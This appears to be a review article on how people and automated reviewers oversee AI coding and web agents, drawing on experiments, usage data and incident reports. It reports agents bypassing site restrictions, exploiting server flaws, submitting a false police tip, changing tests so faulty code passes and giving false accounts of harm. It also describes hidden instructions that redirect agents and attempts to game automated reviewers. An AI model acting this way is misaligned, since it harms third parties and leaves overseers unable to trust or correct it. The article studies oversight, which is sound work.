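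Comparisons between two arrangements on the same model seem to hold up better than the pass rates themselves. Opus 4.8 with the general procedure passed 40% of the prior-authorisation tasks in one run and 32% in another, but both times it passed 16 percentage points more than in the matching run without the procedure. The task-specific definitions also worked about as well on its successor, Opus 5, which passed 72% of the same tasks.

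An organisation will therefore benefit more from copying these test designs than from relying on their scores. It can rerun its own scenarios whenever the model changes, and ask someone who did not write the rules to write the answer key. It should also send the escalated cases to its actual reviewers, because a simulated supervisor that approves within 1.2 seconds cannot show whether a person would have noticed the problem.

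## Experiments with human reviewers

Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, mentioned earlier, compared its automated reviewer with 1,053 paid professional testers. The company published the results in August 2026, when it made the reviewer the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on most plans.

The testers, hired through a research vendor, worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The agent asked permission for its actions, and partway through each session the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on the same commands.

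| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The gap is far too large to be due to chance. The counts also suggest that the testers and the automated reviewer tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the automated reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People who saw only a few requests a day might do better.

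Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which looks like approval fatigue, especially as the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had refused at the early rate, about 179 would have stopped the command instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. Breaks and shorter shifts would therefore have helped far less than in Turan's simulation. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the command at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

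### What the comparison leaves out

The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned that a destructive command hardly matters in a test environment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that such stakes matter. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias, and five of those nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the task. Four others found no automation bias, and all four had experts doing tasks that matched their work. Developers working on their own projects may therefore refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but nobody has measured their refusal rate.

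The comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate for both the software and the human reviewers. The software probably didn't reach its 89% catch rate by blocking nearly everything, since it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of real actions in Anthropic's earlier test. Customers refuse about 3% of permission requests in ordinary use, so people probably don't make up for their low catch rate by interrupting less often. But these figures come from different actions and, for the software, an earlier version, so they are a weak substitute for counting misses and false alarms in the same sessions.

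A single, blatant command also tests only whether people refuse something obviously dangerous, not how much harm they would allow in a month of normal work. The harder cases involve consent. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that the earlier version had missed, it found that the software had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Users have an advantage over any automated reviewer because they know what they meant, but testers working on somebody else's project could make little use of that advantage.

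Anthropic sells the product, chose the commands and benefits if customers let the agent run for longer without interruption. The article also doesn't list the commands or say how many different ones there were, so the 89% could come from a narrow set. These concerns don't make the counts wrong, and a gap of 75 percentage points is large enough that some of it would remain after correcting for a good deal of bias. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that automated review is better than constant confirmation, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the company's related claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

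### Approving an assistant's everyday actions

People do much better in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured safety, useful work and review burden together in an independent experiment. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

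One group had to approve each action. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
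| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model screens first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Participant's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Participants who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the overreach and still let through 94% of the necessary actions. This is much better than the result in Anthropic's test, but the task was easier in several ways. The requests described each action in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had regular reminders to be careful. One overreach action, calling the airport to confirm a flight, seemed so harmless that 88% of this group approved it. Without that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. The rate at which people catch an agent's bad actions evidently varies.

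The model escalated all seven overreach actions, but participants approved 46% of them. It also escalated three of the 11 necessary actions and allowed the other eight, so blocking every escalated action would have stopped all the overreach along with three necessary actions. Escalation isn't a safe outcome in itself, and organisations should count what people decide afterwards. Similarly, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-using agents in which the choice of strategy affected which problematic actions people saw more than it affected their ability to correct them.

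Standing rules gave the weakest protection. Participants who set them chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they were later asked about. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed every action (95% interval: 8 to 32 points). Yan had added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, but the gap was similar without them. It is unclear why this group approved more. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference.

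### What the approver sees

Reviewers may also approve dangerous actions because the request leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that the report contains the raw rows.

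In November 2026 they reported an experiment with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, and half the requests were unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Acceptable requests refused | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
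| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The summary briefly described the earlier steps and the pending one together, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not indicate whether this broke the user's instructions. Volunteers also had links to the events behind each statement.

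Extra information clearly helped. Between the first screen and the last, refusals of unsafe requests rose by 31 percentage points and refusals of acceptable ones by only 6, so volunteers became better at telling the two apart, not just more cautious. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the benefit of organising them into a summary is much less certain. After adjustment, volunteers approved an estimated 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the summary than with the log, but the interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more. In cases that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the summary and 7 of 30 with the log. The analysis was exploratory, so a larger study should test the summary again before anyone relies on it.

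When unsafe requests are rare, the fuller screens also require more review time and cause more wrongful refusals for each unsafe approval they prevent. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe and that the error rates and decision times stay the same. Replacing the short description with the consequence summary would then prevent one unsafe approval in about 3,200 requests. Over those requests, reviewers would spend about 15 extra hours and wrongly refuse about 190 more acceptable actions. Volunteers who expected half the requests to be unsafe were probably more alert than employees would be, so the trade-off in practice could be worse. It would make more sense to use a fuller screen only for actions that software has already flagged as risky.

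All the summaries in the experiment were correct, which a real deployment can't guarantee, so whether people would notice a wrong one remains untested. When Hossain and colleagues separately tested the monitoring software behind the summaries, it identified 89% of 120 violations. They also used it to block actions without human review, on different cases from those the volunteers saw. For one agent, the number of runs in which an unsafe action took effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed acceptable tasks fell from 104 to 100.

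A clearer interface can also raise reviewers' confidence more than their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who used an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested the work and looked over its results, but missed a hidden defect when they left out the particular check that could have revealed it. Their confidence was similar across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely.

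### Evidence that comes with finished work

A reviewer can ask an agent to supply evidence with its finished work. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) tested this with coding agents. A delegation contract sets out the task, the files and commands the agent may use, the tests to run and the evidence to return. Schmalbach gave agents ten small programming tasks, either as an ordinary request or with a contract, across 64 runs. Four of the runs also required a fuller evidence template.

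Contracts changed the agents' reports much more than their work on the tasks. The share of reports that listed the changed files with reasons rose from 7% to 93%, and the share that stated known limitations rose from 0% to 80%. Reviewers' average rating of the evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 on a five-point scale. Every run passed the hidden tests and stayed within its permitted files, with or without a contract. Contracts also increased the agents' running time by 38%, from about 33 to 45 seconds.

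Schmalbach used language models from the same family as the agents in place of human reviewers. Each run had three reviewers, for a total of 192 reviews, but Schmalbach did not measure review time. Reports written under a contract were on average more than twice as long, so a human reviewer might need more time to read them or have less time to look for missing information. Because all the work was correct, the experiment could not test whether better evidence helps a reviewer reject bad work. In one run, two of the three reviewers did notice that the report was inaccurate, as it claimed that four tests had been failing when only two had.

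In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), fifteen participants reviewed proposed software changes, each with an AI agent of their choice. The study scored the 75 outputs that participants and their agents produced together, so it did not test people working alone. About half the reviews used ordinary materials. The others also used materials based on a governance manifest, a file in which a project defines its risk levels, the evidence it requires and who must approve what.

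With the manifest materials, 37 of 38 outputs gave the correct risk level, compared with 15 of 37 with the ordinary materials. All 22 errors in the ordinary condition understated the risk. The difference is less impressive because only the manifest materials included the project's risk information, and participants without it had to guess how the project would classify a change. Nearly all outputs were correct about whether the change could proceed or needed more evidence, with 36 of 37 right in the ordinary condition and all 38 right with the manifest.

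Reviewers can't apply a project's rules if nobody shows them the rules, which is a problem in many projects. In an audit of 50 public code repositories, Gao and colleagues found instructions for AI agents in 29, but only two asked for specific evidence with AI-assisted or high-risk changes. Participants rated the helpfulness of the manifest materials at 6.1 out of 7, compared with 3.3 for the comparison materials. The study did not measure review time or workload, so it can't show whether writing and reading a manifest saves effort.

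### Earlier research on over-reliance

Psychologists studied these problems in other kinds of automation long before AI agents existed. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse (relying on automation too much) from disuse (relying on it too little), according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). Later work divided the errors caused by automation bias into commission errors, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes as following wrong advice, and omission errors, which it describes as missing problems that the system did not flag. Anthropic's testers made something like a commission error when they approved the planted command. A reviewer who sees only the actions that software flags is more exposed to omission errors.

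Researchers usually measure errors of commission more strictly than Anthropic did. They count the cases in which a person first judges correctly, then changes their mind after seeing the system's wrong answer (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026). This separates the system's influence from the person's own mistakes. Anthropic's testers did not judge the command beforehand, so some may have approved it because they didn't understand it, not because they trusted the agent.

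Divided attention and the effort of making corrections can both contribute to over-reliance. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. The review found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system, and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. An approval screen that takes one click to approve but requires an explanation to reject would probably have the same effect.

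*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experienced radiologists were also affected, but less. The same paper cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI system read applications less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If that holds more widely, improving a system can weaken its human oversight, so a reviewer's catch rate measured before an upgrade may overstate how many errors they catch afterward.

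Explanations do not reliably reduce over-reliance on AI. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people accept more of the AI's recommendations, whether those were right or wrong. Later work, which *Trusting the Tool* also cites, found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than working it out alone. The results from Hossain and colleagues fit this finding, since the extra facts on screen let volunteers check a request against the user's instructions. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance.

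In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, most of which used older systems that classify or predict. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working separately by 0.23. The combination beat the better of the two when people were stronger than the AI, and fell short when the AI was stronger. In one case described in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%.

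The same researchers updated the analysis in October 2026 with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new, and found much the same pattern (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, the shortfall appeared in two nearly separate sets of studies, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to older systems.

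The update is more encouraging about explanations, which were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is compatible with the finding by Bansal and colleagues, because if an AI is usually right, people who accept more of its answers will do better on average even while they let more of its mistakes through. People and AIs working together also did better when they handled different parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish causes.

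Most of the experiments scored overall performance and gave no extra weight to rare, severe mistakes, so organisations should not rely on these averages to decide whether a person reviews an agent's dangerous actions. A reviewer who spoils several good results but prevents the deletion of one database may lower the average and still be worth having. An organisation can find out whether a human reviewer is worth having only by testing the person and the automated reviewer separately and together.

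## Usage data, interviews and incident reports on deployed agents

Companies that run coding agents can log almost everything the agents do. OpenAI (2026) records its users' prompts, each decision to approve a command, the command's result and any network connection that its system blocks. When a security alert shows an agent doing something unusual, an AI program reads these logs to work out what the user had asked for, and security staff review its analysis. A company can use the logs to count approvals exactly, but they don't record which approvals were mistakes.

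### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

In April 2026 OpenAI added an automated reviewer, Auto-review, to its coding agent, Codex. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands without network access. It needs permission to go beyond these limits. Under Auto-review, a second AI agent grants or refuses that permission after considering the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

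| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
| – approved | 713 |
| – denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| – denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, users would have had to answer 720 requests instead of 3. The exact ratio depends on the type of work and the sandbox's settings, but the reduction in review burden is very large. The snapshot doesn't show whether the agents finished their tasks properly or whether the 713 approvals were right.

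The reviewer approved 99% of the 720 actions it checked. A very good reviewer or a very bad one could produce that figure, depending on how many of the actions were dangerous. The three invented cases below each have 713 approvals and 7 denials.

| Dangerous actions among the 720 | Dangerous actions denied | Acceptable actions denied | Dangerous actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
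| 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 72 | 7 | 0 | 65 |

The reviewer is slightly overcautious in the first case and misses nine out of ten dangers in the last. The approval rate therefore does not show that the system is safe or that the reviewer is negligent.

OpenAI's synthetic tests make the last case less likely. The reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far on its own initiative, for example by weakening security settings. It denied 99.3% of cases in which hidden instructions led the agent to run malicious code, leak secrets or upload data. It rejected at least one action in 96.1% of a harder set of agent runs. OpenAI used invented cases because its own traffic contained too few dangerous ones, so these rates apply to real work only if the real dangers are about as easy to spot. The rates also depend on what counts as dangerous. When the tests of hidden instructions included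 deletions and data tampering, the catch rate fell to 90.2%, but Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional missed actions too minor to block.

OpenAI also ran the reviewer on a sample of real requests from March 2026 that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This rate measures agreement with users, who may have approved requests they shouldn't have. The other 0.9% would be worth examining individually, since each is either a false alarm or a user's mistake.

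Experts could check more directly by examining a random sample of the approved actions. If 1% were dangerous, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1 in 713 were dangerous, the sample would need to be about 2,100 for the same chance. The experts should also sample the 9,280 actions that nobody reviewed, because an agent can do damage inside a sandbox too. Adversarial testers have gotten harmful actions past both OpenAI's and Anthropic's automated reviewers, so neither reviewer can guarantee safety.

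### Approvals and harm at Anthropic

Human approval rates are just as hard to interpret. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic suggests that many people approve individual commands by reflex and look harder at plans. That is plausible, especially since its paid testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands, but the difference in rejection rates adds little to that evidence. Most permission requests are for routine commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve. A plan contains many decisions, and users often reject a plan just to ask for a change.

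The 97% also leaves out actions that no longer trigger a permission request. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so either about a quarter or about half of users had in effect turned off approval for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips permission checks. OpenAI likewise found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". A company could therefore truthfully report that people decide every permission request, even if most of its agents' risky actions never generate one.

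Anthropic has also compared the harm that occurs under manual approval and automated review. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review, and the rate was lower with automated review at every level of severity.

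These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they are hard to compare. Suppose each arrangement had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although both arrangements were equally harmful. Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged each kind of session, or how many sessions it graded.

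Automated review was still optional at the time, so users also chose which arrangement to use. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product site, describes how this can distort the comparison. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, normally uses automated review but checks each action by hand when working on production infrastructure. That is sensible, but if many people do the same, the sessions with the most potential for serious harm end up in the manual group.

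Another bias probably works in the opposite direction, against automated review. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under automated review than under the previous default. If its sessions are also longer, each session gives it more chances to cause harm, and the gap per hour of work would be larger than the gap per session. Anthropic could settle the question by assigning the two arrangements at random and counting harm across all sessions. Until then, the data are some evidence that automated review isn't much worse than manual approval as people practise it, but they don't show that it more than halves the harm.

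Denials are no easier to interpret than approvals. Gusto found at least one denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the automated reviewer is useful. But at the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured for an earlier version of the reviewer, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one denial. Gusto would need to check which actions the reviewer denied to tell whether the denials were justified.

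### What happens to finished code

On most software teams, a developer submits finished code as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

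The company met its goal: the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that developers' own use of AI raised their output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to AI.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

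| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all the decline in human review was in reviews where the reviewer wrote something. Since the total number of pull requests also tripled, the number that no other person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Whether the company met a duty of "human review" in April 2026 depends on the definition, because 68% of changes had some human review but only 21% had a review that left evidence of thought.

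Even so, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but many problems don't lead to a revert, because somebody first has to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo it. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may go unnoticed for longer, and a security hole may stay hidden until an attacker finds it. Reverts also don't show whether the code has become harder to maintain, or whether anyone still understands it.

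Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times and all pull requests 1.8 times. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. But this comparison excludes later fixes and fixes by other developers.

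The share of changes that are reverted can stay flat while the number of reverts grows. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold. If each revert affected customers as much as before, customers experienced more failures even though the average change was no worse. A company should therefore track both the share and the number of reverts, along with outages, security incidents and how long faults go undiscovered.

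This company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so its gains were probably larger than average. The decline in review may be more widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses code repositories from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use were formally reviewed by another person. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few prolific accounts may explain it. For accounts that used automation to submit large numbers of pull requests, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

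Automated code review creates extra checking work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of developers said they check whether AI-written comments on the pull requests they review are valid. The survey found no evidence that using AI for review removes the difficulty of coping with more code. A company that measures review burden should include the time spent checking these comments.

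### How developers check agents' work

Interviews can reveal checking that logs don't record. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits and standing instructions before the agent started, worked out a plan with it, occasionally watched it run, and reviewed what it produced. They put considerable effort into planning because a good plan reduced the review needed later. Some argued with the agent over its design, or wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show it what they wanted. This supports the view that many of the rejected plans in Anthropic's data were a normal part of the work.

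Reviewing the agent's code was harder. Developers found it slow to understand code they had not written, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. They also had to review the code again after each correction, because the agent might have altered other parts while fixing the fault. Counting each pull request as one review therefore understates the review burden.

The developers coped by taking four shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer, who had released a feature in a programming language learned within the past month, had read every line and said the code "looked legit".

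Developers also checked more when the stakes were higher. One approved every line individually because colleagues would make decisions based on how the code worked, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. A rule requiring the same review for both would waste time on the demonstrations.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Agents now often work for hours, which makes it harder to watch them and review their output. The interviews are therefore better evidence that these shortcuts exist than of how common they are today.

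### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. It classifies 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that had not been shown to cause harm. An AI agent labelled most of the reports, and the researchers reviewed its labels.

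Several of these reports show how the developers' shortcuts can fail. Some agents changed the tests so that faulty code would pass. In 38 reports, an agent ignored an instruction from its user, so a sound plan does not guarantee what the agent will do. Summaries are also unreliable, since in cases where the agent's reaction to the harm was known, it continued as if nothing had happened 68% of the time and gave a false account 11% of the time.

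Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the agent asked, but the user couldn't tell from the request what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Reading such requests more closely would not have helped much, which fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that people refuse more unsafe requests when the screen shows the consequences.

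These counts can't show how risky it is to let an agent act without asking. About 28% of the reports involved automatic approval, and about 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start without permission checks. These similar percentages don't mean that skipping the checks makes little difference, because the reports cover 13 products over two years, and nobody knows how many sessions they came from or how much work each session involved. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex also don't show which is safer, since a popular product will attract more reports.

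The reports are more useful for learning what goes wrong and whether people can repair it. Of the incidents and attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on, such as damage to system files. A sandbox could prevent much of that, but not harm to the project's own files. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user suffered a loss they couldn't fully recover from. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, but the true share is surely lower, because people can't report damage they never discover.

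Zhong and colleagues propose holding an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the system as without it, and users had fewer requests to answer. This seems a better use of people's attention than approving commands one at a time, although the user still has to notice the problem in the final review. The system can't undo a password leak, so it asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

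### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents the company found in its own work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

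In the best-documented case, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been told to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them.

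A simple count of completed tasks might have included this as a success, because the agent chose a task and finished it. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has identified as minimal, but in this case the police website's spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, limited the impact. The submission was still a realised violation, and a measure based only on harm would have missed it. Organisations should also measure how long discovery takes, because review after the fact is supposed to catch errors in time to correct them. After 81 days, a false tip that had reached detectives could have wasted a great deal of their time.

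Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Automated review depends on a similar tendency, since a denial does little harm if the agent finds another way to finish. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent did so after four of the seven denied actions. A company should count such a case as a safe recovery only after checking that the new route was permitted. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game its reviewer and stops the agent after repeated denials.

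Anthropic responded by modifying its training. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Cutting off access is more dependable than modifying training because it doesn't rely on the model's behaviour, but it may make the evaluations less realistic. The published cases don't show how often such actions occur, and they include only those Anthropic found. A company that searched less thoroughly could therefore report fewer cases and look safer.

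### Redesigning oversight or automating it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of current agents makes human oversight worse. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over in the rare moments when they must. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same of people who supervise AI agents, and summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn of a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, and developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

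Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give the overseer's needs the same priority as the agent's capability. An agent could ask its user to record a judgement before it reveals its own recommendation, and present related actions together instead of interrupting for each. Employers could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and stop people from granting approvals that benefit them. They could also test whether oversight is working by planting known errors and checking whether reviewers spend longer on more complex actions. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may game the measures. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder.

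Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a person can judge a search result at leisure, but has to authorise an agent's actions while keeping track of a long plan. This is a real difference, though the developers who moved their effort into planning had adapted to some extent. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but don't think these will solve the problem, because they don't help someone who is exhausted or lacks the expertise to judge them. They also respond to those who expect better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary, arguing that laws require oversight now and that approvals from inattentive people are a poor basis for training.

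Their paper reviews existing research and does not test its proposals. Much of the evidence on declining skills comes from people who used AI to write or make decisions, not from people who supervised agents for months. Passi also worked on the developer interviews, which the paper cites repeatedly, so the two sources are not fully independent. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so decline is not the whole problem. The usual approval screen seems to fail even with fresh reviewers, which strengthens the case for redesign.

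Many users have turned off approval for most commands. Anthropic's automated reviewer ignores their broadest approval rules, so it checks commands that would otherwise run without review. It also can't be influenced by the agent's explanations, because it sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic found that the reviewer did worse on a test of overreach when it could also see the agent's text and the results of its commands. In one incident inside the company, the reviewer stopped an agent that was about to shut down processes on roughly two thousand computing units and delete training jobs. But Anthropic concedes that the early version was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

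The two positions are more compatible than they appear, because Mitchell and colleagues also propose automated checks and fixed limits, so that people decide only what requires human judgement. It is harder to know how well a person will handle the few requests that remain. At OpenAI's rate of 3 in 10,000, a developer whose agent takes 1,000 actions a day would get a request about every three days. The developer would get little practice, and there would be few opportunities to plant test requests, because even one a week would be a noticeable share of the total.

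It would be better to plant errors in plans and finished code, which people still review regularly, and to require approval of individual actions only when they are hard to undo or affect other people. Some engineers in Vorwerck's article already work this way. Kunsman checks changes to production systems by hand. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, leaves agents running overnight but reads every code review that Claude writes before it goes to a colleague. At the healthcare company Garner Health, Evan Magnussen has set the automated reviewer not to approve messages to other people.

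## Trials and field data from medicine and driverless cars

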